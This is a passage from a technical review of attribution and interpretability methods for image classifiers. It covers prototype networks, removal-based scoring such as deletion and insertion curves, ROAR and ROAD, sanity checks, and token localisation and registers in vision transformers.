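multiplied by a weight that Sacha and colleagues varied from 0 to 10. The second pass increases training time by about 40% on average.

The second part, masking augmentation, adds almost no time. It places one to six random rectangles on half of the training images, with each rectangle covering between 10% and 50% of the image's width and height. The code fills each rectangle with grey or random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels.

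On the bird photographs, masking augmentation alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on changed images to 77.0%. The alignment loss alone, at its highest weight, reduced activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy on changed images was 66.5%, slightly below the baseline. TesNet's best version did not use the alignment loss. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, however, masking augmentation alone left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28.3%, compared with 28.4% before, while adding the alignment loss reduced it to 1.3%.

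ProtoPool improved the least. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) explains that ProtoPool scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity over all cells. This is meant to make prototypes more local, but it also makes the score depend directly on every part of the image.

A network can score better on this benchmark without becoming more local. Masking augmentation trains a network to tolerate damaged surroundings, so the network could resist the optimised changes while still relying on ordinary surroundings. The alignment loss targets this reliance more directly because it hides the surroundings completely. With either method, the receptive field is still wider than the image, and the corrected scores apply to the retrained network, not the original.

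### Narrower receptive fields

With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-34, and before any correction, ProtoPNet's activation change was 7.0% and its location change 17.9%. TesNet's were 1.0% and 15.0%. Sacha and colleagues consider VGG's narrower receptive field the likely reason these changes were smaller than with ResNet-34. The field is 212 pixels wide, less than a quarter the width of ResNet-34's. Accuracy still fell by 6.1 points for ProtoPNet and 6.7 for TesNet, so the narrower field did not make predictions much more stable.

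The theoretical width of the receptive field may not be the whole explanation. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of an image a prototype's score depends on by deleting the most relevant pixels first. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the image reduced the score by more than 80%. With VGG-19 it took about 7%, which suggests a larger effective field despite the smaller theoretical one. The benchmark used different versions of VGG and ResNet, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

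Xu-Darme and colleagues also show how an enlarged map can mislead someone checking a network for bias. In ProtoTree, 51.9% of the highlighted regions in test photographs missed the bird almost entirely, as if the network were relying on branches and sky. When the team traced the same scores back through all the layers to the pixels with prototypical relevance propagation, a variant of LRP, only 0.5% of the regions missed the bird. LRP can make maps look better localised than they should, but a deletion test also favoured the traced maps. Removing up to 2% of the pixels left an average of 65% of the score when the pixels were selected using the traced map, and 95% when they were selected using the enlarged map.

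### Finding the pixels that drive one cell

The benchmark measures whether pixels outside a box matter, but not where the influential pixels are. FAME, the method that Zhang and Günther used on the photograph of a bear, looks for them directly. To push the activations of cell k towards zero, it updates all the pixels in steps:

x̄ ← x̄ − η · ∇ / max|∇|

Here ∇ is the gradient of Σ_c |a_kc|, the total size of the cell's activations, with respect to the pixels. Dividing by the largest gradient means that the most sensitive pixel value moves by exactly η in each step, and the others move proportionally less. Zhang and Günther set η to 1/255, one brightness level, and take 500 steps. The map for that cell is the absolute difference between the final and original images, converted to greyscale and slightly blurred.

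In ResNet-101, the areas of the bear photograph that drive single cells vary so much in size that a Gaussian of fixed width, as in the enlargement method of Kim, Koo and colleagues, cannot represent them. In the face networks with 50 and 101 layers, the evidence behind the top row of cells is spread out and also shifted towards the centre of the face. This hardly happens with 34 layers.

This displacement occurs even though face networks flatten their final feature map instead of pooling it. Each cell has its own weights, so its position matters to the rest of the network. One possible reason for the displacement is that in aligned face photographs the top row lies over the hair and forehead, which are less informative about identity than the eyes and nose.

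The evidence on single cells is mostly pictures. Zhang and Günther show complete grids of cells for three image classifiers and three face networks, but do not measure what share of the change falls beneath each cell. The pictures also depend on the settings. The software scales each map to its own maximum, which hides how strongly the cell depends on the image overall. For maps of whole predictions, Zhang and Günther found that using more than 300 steps mainly added background activity, so the standard 500 steps might make some cells look less local than they are.

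The FAME paper does report numbers for a related use of the method, lowering the logit of a class instead of the activations of a cell. It compares the resulting maps with those from CAM methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Overlap compares the part of a map above half its maximum with the object's bounding box. The removal score, from the ROAD test, is higher when removing the top-ranked pixels harms the prediction more.

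| Method | Overlap with object | Removal score, 10% of pixels | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23.4% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 33.1% | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |
| FAME | 29.1% | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |

FullGrad-CAM, which combines gradients from all layers, has the best overlap. FAME is best at identifying a small set of important pixels, but falls behind both CAM methods when half the image is removed. Its lead at 10% is unsurprising because it selects pixels by how much changing them lowers the logit.

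For face recognition, the comparison suggests that averaging the gradients weakens Grad-CAM more than enlarging its map does. On pairs of frontal and profile photographs, Zhang and Günther removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the 101-layer network's accuracy throughout the process. A lower average means a better map. The average was 74.9% for Grad-CAM, 59.3% for a version with a separate gradient for every cell, and 55.8% for FAME. Keeping the gradients separate therefore accounted for most of the improvement over Grad-CAM, without tracing anything back to the pixels. FAME took about six times as long as Grad-CAM.

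### Possible and typical dependence

Both experiments use optimised changes, which rarely occur in photographs, so a critic can argue that they show what could influence a cell rather than what usually does. A rough calculation supports this. In a 224×224 image, up to about 135,000 colour values lie outside the box. Suppose the score is approximately linear and equally sensitive to each of them. An optimised change pushes every value in the direction that lowers the score, so its total effect is proportional to 135,000. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is proportional to the square root of 135,000, about 370. The optimised change therefore has roughly 370 times the effect of the noise, so the 23.7% drop in ProtoPNet's score could come from a very weak dependence on each distant pixel.

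A single counterexample refutes the claim that the highlighted region alone determines the score, even if the change to the surrounding pixels was optimised against the network. However, because the benchmark uses optimised changes, its percentages do not estimate how much the surrounding pixels normally affect a score. To measure that, researchers need changes that were not optimised against the network.

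In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested vision transformers that explain their predictions through parts of an object. They replaced regions of the image with its mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Removing every part but one changed between 8% and 52% of the evidence that a typical method assigned to the remaining part. When they replaced the part itself with the mean colour, existing networks still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence. Large flat patches are unnatural, but that alone is unlikely to explain these high figures, because their own network, which processes each part separately, kept only 3% under the same treatment.

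Information about the rest of an object also reaches a part's features in unaltered photographs. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of one part of a bird from the features of another. With DINOv3, a widely used vision transformer, features from the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as features from the right one. Some of this could reflect real correlations, since a bird's head often indicates the colour of its wings. But cutting out the part before running the network greatly reduced the effect, so much of the information must have moved between locations inside the network. The information is therefore available in the part's features, although a particular classifier might not use it.

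Optimised changes can also understate dependence, because they are small enough to leave the surroundings recognisable. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) ran the benchmark on ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. Activation changed by only 2.9%, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%. They concluded that ProtoViT was at least as robust as the convolutional prototype networks, though not immune to misalignment. But ProtoViT subtracts the class token, which summarises the whole image, from each patch token before comparing it with a prototype, so its scores depend on distant patches by design. When Tomczyk and colleagues processed each of its highlighted regions without the other patches, its accuracy on the bird photographs fell by 82 percentage points, almost to chance. Some of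 that drop reflects the unfamiliar input, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the loss.

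## Removing pixels to score a map

Removal experiments can also score a whole attribution map. If a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, removing the top-ranked regions should harm the prediction faster than removing others. But removing pixels means replacing them with something else, and the replacement also affects the network's output.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two standard curves together with RISE, their attribution method based on random masks. The deletion curve takes four steps:

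1. Rank the pixels or regions by their scores in the map, highest first.
2. Record the probability of the predicted class for the complete image.
3. Replace the regions one after another with a baseline, such as black or the mean colour, and record the probability each time.
4. Compute the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image replaced.

The insertion curve starts from the baseline image and restores the regions in the same order. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. With n equal steps and recorded probabilities p_0 to p_n, the area is

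AUC = (1/n) · [p_0/2 + p_1 + … + p_{n−1} + p_n/2]

For example, suppose an image has four patches and the map ranks them A, B, C, D.

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Reversing the ranking to D, C, B, A would swap the two areas, because deleting D first leaves patches A, B and C, the first three that the original ranking inserts. For a random ranking, the two areas are equal on average.

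*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* defines what the insertion and deletion curves test in terms of f, the probability of the class. A set of regions S is sufficient to the extent that f(only S visible) is high, and necessary to the extent that 1 − f(S removed) is high. A large area under the insertion curve is meant to show that the top-ranked regions are sufficient for the prediction, and a small area under the deletion curve that they are necessary.

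The curves can disagree even if removal has no side effects. Suppose only patches A and B matter, and the probability is 0.9 when the visible patches provide enough evidence and 0.1 otherwise. A second map wrongly ranks the irrelevant patch C above B.

| Evidence needed | Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A or B | A, C, B, D | 0.6 | 0.8 |
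| A and B | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A and B | A, C, B, D | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose a classifier uses patches A and B, but the attribution map highlights only A. Insertion does not detect this omission when either patch is enough for the prediction, because adding A alone restores it. If the network needs both patches, removing A alone destroys the prediction, so deletion does not detect the omission either.

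### When the mask causes the drop

The main objection to these curves is that a masked image is unlike the training data. A classifier trained on complete photographs has not learned to treat a black square as missing information. Its confidence may fall because evidence was removed or because the square was added, and the curve combines both effects.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) responded with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has seen masked images during training, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the class. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. The exceptions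 were VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads, and its map correctly highlights the head. A retrained network could learn to use the tail instead, so its accuracy would barely fall and the faithful map would get a poor score. The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask, since a map that outlines a boat leaves a boat-shaped hole.

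Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, addressed this leak with ROAD, or "remove and debias". They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to recognise, and did not retrain the classifier. This fill suits scattered pixels better than large regions, because in the middle of a large hole the neighbours are missing too, and the fill becomes a smooth patch of colour that few photographs contain.

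Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out patches pushed convolutional networks' predictions towards unrelated classes, even when the patches were irrelevant to the correct class. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so removed patches have to be filled with something. A vision transformer can instead drop the tokens of those patches, which leaves no artificial colour or edge. Jain and colleagues found that this reduced the bias and made debugging tools more reliable.

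Dropping tokens still affects the ones that remain, because self-attention divides each weight by a sum over all tokens. If the dropped tokens had a share r of a token's attention in the first layer, that token's remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so they double when r is one half. Unless training included incomplete images, the later layers then receive mixtures they did not encounter in training.

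The choice between masking and dropping can reverse a comparison. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) developed an attribution method for VideoMamba, a state-space model that classifies videos, and scored it by the insertion area minus the deletion area. One setting controls how strongly the method suppresses positions where the network's layers and channels disagree. They tested a weaker setting on 2,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions. When they ranked patches within each frame and replaced the removed ones with the clip's mean colour, the weaker setting improved the score (standardised difference +2.7). When they dropped the tokens instead, it worsened the score (−6.6). It is therefore unclear which setting is better unless there is a reason to trust one form of removal more.

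### Removal with a global receptive field

A large receptive field makes the side effects of a mask harder to separate from the loss of evidence. Take a network with average pooling and a linear head, and let g_k = w·a_k be the class score of cell k. Covering patch i, which turns the image x into x′, lowers the logit by

(1/K) [g_i(x) − g_i(x′)] + (1/K) Σ_{k≠i} [g_k(x) − g_k(x′)]

In a local-evidence network, each cell depends only on its own patch, so masking one patch doesn't change the other cells. The drop in score is then the patch's own term minus the term for a blank patch, so removal directly checks the map. In ResNet-50, most cells have receptive fields that cover the whole image, so a mask anywhere can change all of those cells.

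Small changes in many cells can lower the logit more than the loss of one cell's evidence. If the covered patch's own cell falls from a score of 2 to 0, the logit drops by 2/49, or 0.041. If the mask also lowers the score of each of the other 48 cells by 0.05, the logit drops by another 0.049. This second drop could come from the loss of information that the other cells had drawn from the patch, or from their response to an unfamiliar grey square, and the logit alone doesn't show which.

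Redundant evidence creates the opposite problem. If a photograph contains two dogs, a local-evidence network adds up their scores, so covering one dog removes its share from the logit. With a global receptive field, a cell can combine the two like the earlier OR function, so covering one dog changes nothing. Even in a local network, the usual curves can hide the drop in the logit because they plot probabilities. With two classes, if the difference between their logits falls from 10 to 8, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9997.

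Removing regions cumulatively exposes redundant evidence once both dogs are gone. But the curve measures each region's effect in an image that is already missing other regions. The effect of removing the thirtieth-ranked region when 29 others are missing may differ greatly from the effect of removing it from the original photograph.

### The August 2026 benchmark

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark published in August 2026, tested whether the rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks also hold on transformers. It used the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images for eight trained networks:

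- ResNet-50, the convolutional reference
- ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with global attention
- Swin-B, with windowed attention
- PVT-v2-B2, which downsamples the keys and values before attention
- MaxViT-S, which combines attention within blocks and across a sparse global grid
- MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of convolution and attention
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2, which use linear attention, a cheaper form without the softmax.

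The benchmark covered 13 methods. Eleven ran on every network: plain gradients (saliency), integrated gradients, input×gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME. The other two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, ran only on ViT-B/16.

For each of its five main measures, the benchmark ranked the 11 methods within each network and used a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differed more than expected by chance. The p-values below are corrected for testing five measures.

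| Measure | What it tests | p | Best average rank | Clearly worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-scoring pixel is in the object's bounding box | 0.0007 | SmoothGrad | Saliency, input×gradient |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the map changes after a small change to the image | 0.0003 | RISE | GradientSHAP, LIME |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | Below 0.0001 | LIME | Saliency, SmoothGrad, occlusion, RISE |
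| Faithfulness estimate | Whether scores match the drops as pixels disappear in ranked order | 0.055 | Not separated | Not separated |
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether scores match the drops for random sets of pixels | 1.0 | Not separated | Not separated |

Only the last two measures test faithfulness by removal, and neither clearly separated the methods. The benchmark did not use deletion or insertion areas.

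The pointing game shows how much an attribution method's score depends on the network. The table gives the share of images in which each method's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's bounding box.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
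| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Input×gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
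| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A random pixel scores about 0.61 because the boxes are large. The rankings transferred only weakly between networks, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

The benchmark attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which gives every cell a global receptive field. In a check of 20 images, the activations in EfficientViT's last feature map were much more evenly spread than Swin's. But a global receptive field cannot be the full explanation, since ViT-B/16 also has one and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model.

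Scoring against exact object outlines lowers all the results. On MaxViT-S, where Grad-CAM had a perfect score, it put 60% of the map's total on the object, the highest share for any method and network in this comparison. An uninformative map would put 18% on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM put 27% on the object and VarGrad put 57%.

Stability varied even more. Grad-CAM++ had a max-sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. According to the benchmark, the difference comes from a fraction in the method's formula whose denominator can approach zero under global attention. A few images dominate the average. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst value was 523. High stability also doesn't guarantee good localization. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 but located objects barely better than chance.

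Faithfulness correlation did so badly partly because of its settings. For each image, the benchmark replaced 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the drops in the prediction with the total attribution scores of the replaced pixels. Each set is only 0.45% of the image, so the prediction may hardly change. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, so the benchmark's standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across images are about what pure noise would produce.

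Averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce that noise to about 0.007. The actual averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, but they did not consistently favour any method. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.085 on EfficientViT-B1 and −0.007 on B2. The benchmark also converted every map to absolute values first, so pixels that count against the class look the same as pixels that support it, although removing the two kinds should have opposite effects.

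The faithfulness estimate came closer to separating the methods, but it often contradicted the pointing game. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score but a faithfulness estimate of −0.093. On the same network, Saliency had a faithfulness estimate of 0.307, the highest of any method on any network, but its pointing score of 0.58 was below chance. The benchmark used one random seed and one configuration per measure. Its networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so it cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of size.

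### Scores that mislead or conflict

Differences in confidence can make maps seem better or worse than they are. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero, makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. Zhang trained the pruned networks to reproduce the original network's predictions, then used one attribution method to compute maps for 2,000 images. To score the maps, Zhang removed pixels by setting them to zero.

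| Network | Confidence | Insertion | Insertion, random ranking | Insertion / confidence | Deletion | Deletion, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.394 | 0.770 | 0.216 | 0.394 |
| 70% pruned | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.301 | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.301 |
| 90% pruned | 0.524 | 0.321 | 0.082 | 0.599 | 0.076 | 0.082 |

The insertion score's lead over a random ranking rose from 0.205 in the original network to 0.256 after 70% pruning, but the score relative to the network's confidence in the complete image fell from 0.770 to 0.738. The lead grew because the random ranking scored worse, as the pruned network needed more of the image before it could recognise anything.

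The deletion areas, where lower normally means a better map, are even more misleading. After 90% pruning, the area fell from 0.216 to 0.076, but a random ranking scored 0.082, so the map had almost no advantage left. Zhang concludes that the lower area reflects a fragile network, not better explanations. Higher confidence can also inflate the insertion area without any pruning. Fine-tuning the original network raised its confidence to 0.889 and its insertion area to 0.708, but the ratio of insertion area to confidence rose only from 0.770 to 0.790.

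Sharper maps can also be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hand signs, using a blurred image as the baseline. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
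|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

According to the sign-language study, its small network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the tight maps leave out context that matters. Confidence fell by 97.4% when the Grad-CAM++ map was used to mask the image and by 53.7% with the Grad-CAM map, but this measure favours broad maps. Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they don't favour a map just for being broad. A compact map can still score poorly if it is zero over most of the image, because the order of those pixels is arbitrary.

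Some methods search directly for rankings with high insertion scores. A greedy search over 64 regions repeatedly adds the region that most raises the score of the partly visible image, which takes about 4,080 network runs per image. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* improves the search by first looking for a good set of regions of a fixed size. On ResNet-101, this raised the insertion area for correctly classified images from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142. With the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 while deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. High insertion scores are weak evidence that such methods are faithful, because the search optimises the same quantity and can exploit any odd response the network has to the baseline.

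A simpler weakness of localisation scores is that a map can score well just by peaking at the centre, where photographers tend to put objects. Trędowicz and colleagues included a control map that always peaks there. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, its peak fell inside a box in 70% of frames. Integrated gradients also scored 70% and Layer-CAM 66%, while MambaLRP, a version of LRP for state-space models, reached 90%. A score near 70% is therefore not evidence that a method's map locates objects better than a fixed guess.

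The centre map even does fairly well on removal. With patches ranked within each frame, its insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.101 on Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling objects. Integrated gradients scored 0.205 and a random ranking −0.031. On a dataset of instructional videos, the centre map's score fell to 0.009. Comparing a method only with a random ranking can therefore reward it for favouring the centre of the frame, where people tend to place their subject.

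### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that removes no pixels. The check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, barely changed when the later layers became random. Its maps largely traced edges in the image, so they looked convincing regardless of what the network had learned.

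The randomisation check exposes methods that ignore the network, such as the centre map, whose correlation with itself after randomisation is 1.00. Trędowicz and colleagues tested four real methods on Something-Something v2 and found correlations between 0.01 and 0.06. In the sign-language study, randomising the last stage and the classification head made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, although the only evidence given is example pictures.

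Passing the check is weak evidence, though, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Grad-CAM passes but highlights the dead zone in the masked VGG. In the video experiment, integrated gradients had the lowest correlation, 0.01, but its removal score of 0.205 was less than half MambaLRP's 0.451. A map of random numbers generated from the network's weights would also pass. Failing can be ambiguous too. For example, if a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, both maps contain traces of the same image.

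A related check changes the class instead of the weights. Trędowicz and colleagues compared the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, and found correlations of 0.71 for Layer-CAM and 0.70 for MambaLRP. This similarity could be legitimate, since two similar actions may depend on the same hands and objects. When they used a random class instead, MambaLRP's correlation fell to −0.09, while Layer-CAM's was still 0.70. This suggests that Layer-CAM's maps depend too little on the class.

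### What removal scores can rank

Removing pixels can reveal an error that tests with dead zones miss. In the earlier network where two cells carry each other's patches, the contents (1, 3) give a logit of 4 and the map (3, 1). Deleting patches in the map's order gives logits of 4, 3 and 0, with an area under the curve of 2.5. The correct order gives 4, 1 and 0, with an area of 1.5. A smaller area is better, so deletion gives the correct map the better score, and the test doesn't require access to the cells.

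This comparison works because both maps are tested on the same network and image with the same baseline, so removal scores can show which map better identifies the regions that matter for that kind of removal. The result is more convincing if it holds with several baselines, for both curves, and against random and centre controls. The scores cannot rank maps from different networks in the same way, as the pruned transformers show. A good score also does not mean that a map is specific to one network, since researchers have used heatmaps from BagNets, a family of local-evidence networks, to choose which pixels to mask in other networks.

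An area of 2.5 looks wrong only when compared with 1.5. Both orders of two patches are easy to try, but 49 regions have about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, too many to try, so no one knows the best achievable area for a real photograph. A random ranking provides a lower reference point, and a greedy search often finds a better ranking than ordinary attribution methods, but neither gives the optimum.

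Deletion and insertion also ignore the size of the scores. The maps (10, 1, 0.1, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 1) rank four patches in the same order, so their curves are identical, even though the first map gives the top patch 90% of the credit and the second only 40%. Neither curve can therefore show an engineer whether a watermark supplies 90% or 40% of the evidence.

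## Measurements inside vision transformers

Researchers can read every token and attention weight in a vision transformer, so they don't have to infer from the output alone how the network used each patch. They have used this access to test whether a final token still describes its own patch and to build maps that trace a prediction back to the input.

### Token mixing in one layer

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write a self-attention layer as

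F(X) = A(X) X W + B

The rows of X are the tokens, A(X) is the matrix of attention weights, W is a fixed learned projection and B is a bias. W is applied to each token separately, so positions exchange information only through A(X), the token-mixing matrix.

Suppose a photograph has three patches showing a dog's head, a blank wall and the dog's tail. For simplicity, let each patch's token carry one number for its evidence for the class "dog": 4 for the head, 0 for the wall and 1 for the tail.

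| Token | Weight on head | Weight on wall | Weight on tail | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.60 |
| Wall | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.90 |
| Tail | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The weights in each row come from a softmax. The wall token's scaled products are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The token's new value is 0.7×4 + 0.2×0 + 0.1×1 = 2.9.

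After one layer, the wall token holds the most evidence for "dog", and almost all of it came from the head token. If the network averages the three tokens, the logit is 2.58, and a class activation map (CAM) gives the wall the largest share. Grouping the same sum by source gives 2.40 to the head, 0 to the wall and 0.18 to the tail.

Grouping by source treats the attention weights as fixed, but they depend on the image too. If we drop the wall token, the softmax rescales the weights of the other two, and the logit rises to 3.13. The wall was lowering the logit by taking attention weight away from the head, yet the source sum gives the wall a score of 0.

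Real layers also have a shortcut that adds each token's old vector to its new one. If the old vectors carry the same evidence as the values, the totals become 6.6, 2.9 and 3.25, and the head again has the highest total. How local a final token stays therefore depends on the balance between shortcuts and attention over many layers, and that balance has to be measured in trained networks.

### How well final tokens keep their location

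*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared each final token with the input patches at every position. Its measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when images with similar vectors in one set also have similar vectors in the other. In transformers that classify from a class token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. The cells of a ResNet were much less specific to their own positions.

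When they trained a transformer with average pooling, its final tokens were far less localised. They also trained linear classifiers on single tokens, using ten images per class. In the average-pooled model, a classifier trained on one final token was about as accurate as one trained on all the tokens pooled together. In the class-token model, classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly, probably because those tokens had stayed local. This is a problem for CAM, because its identity requires average pooling, which made the final tokens less local.

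Raghu and colleagues attribute much of the localisation to the shortcut connections. The tokens' effective receptive fields became much more global about halfway through the network but kept a strong peak on each token's own patch. The peak was weaker in the output of the attention layers before the shortcut was added.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found more mixing at the end of a class-token model. They applied ViT-B/16's classification head, normally used on the class token, to single final patch tokens without retraining. Accuracy averaged 75.75%, compared with 84.20% for the class token. They also cut the class token off from the patches until the last layer, and the network still reached 78.61% accuracy. They conclude that patch tokens keep their spatial information until the last layer, which acts like a learned form of average pooling.

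A token can resemble its own patch more than any other patch and still contain enough information to classify the whole image, so these findings are less contradictory than they look. Raghu's similarity measure compares positions with each other and does not show how much of a token's content is local.

### High-norm tokens and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens that had lost much of their local content. In the giant version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most were below 100. The high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mainly in uniform background areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to compare what high-norm and ordinary tokens contained.

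| Linear model's task | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the token's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels | Error 18.4 | Error 25.2 |
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Identify aircraft models | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Identify car models | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse the tokens for those patches to store information about the whole image. An attribution map that highlights such a token may therefore place evidence about a car over an empty patch of sky.

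As a remedy, they added register tokens, which are extra learnable tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. With four registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on an object-discovery test rose from 35.3 to 55.4. On the same test, the score of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and text, fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

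Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the main findings for the giant DINOv2 but not for every transformer. They also found high-norm tokens in some smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models, but not in the small DINOv2. In PVT-b2, which shrinks its token grid in stages, a linear model recovered the position of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy, so a high norm does not reliably indicate that a token has lost information about its position.

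Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By editing the activations of such neurons, they could move the high-norm tokens to any patches they chose, and the peaks in the attention map moved with them. Shifting the high-norm tokens to an extra, untrained token left DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy at 86.3%, whereas switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. Classification evidently depends on the information stored in these tokens, but that information can be stored outside the image patches. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, reduced the high norms without extra tokens by adding a bias to the attention layers.

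Registers make attention maps cleaner but not necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split the output of the class token's last attention layer into two parts:

o = Σ_patches α_i v_i + Σ_registers α_j v_j

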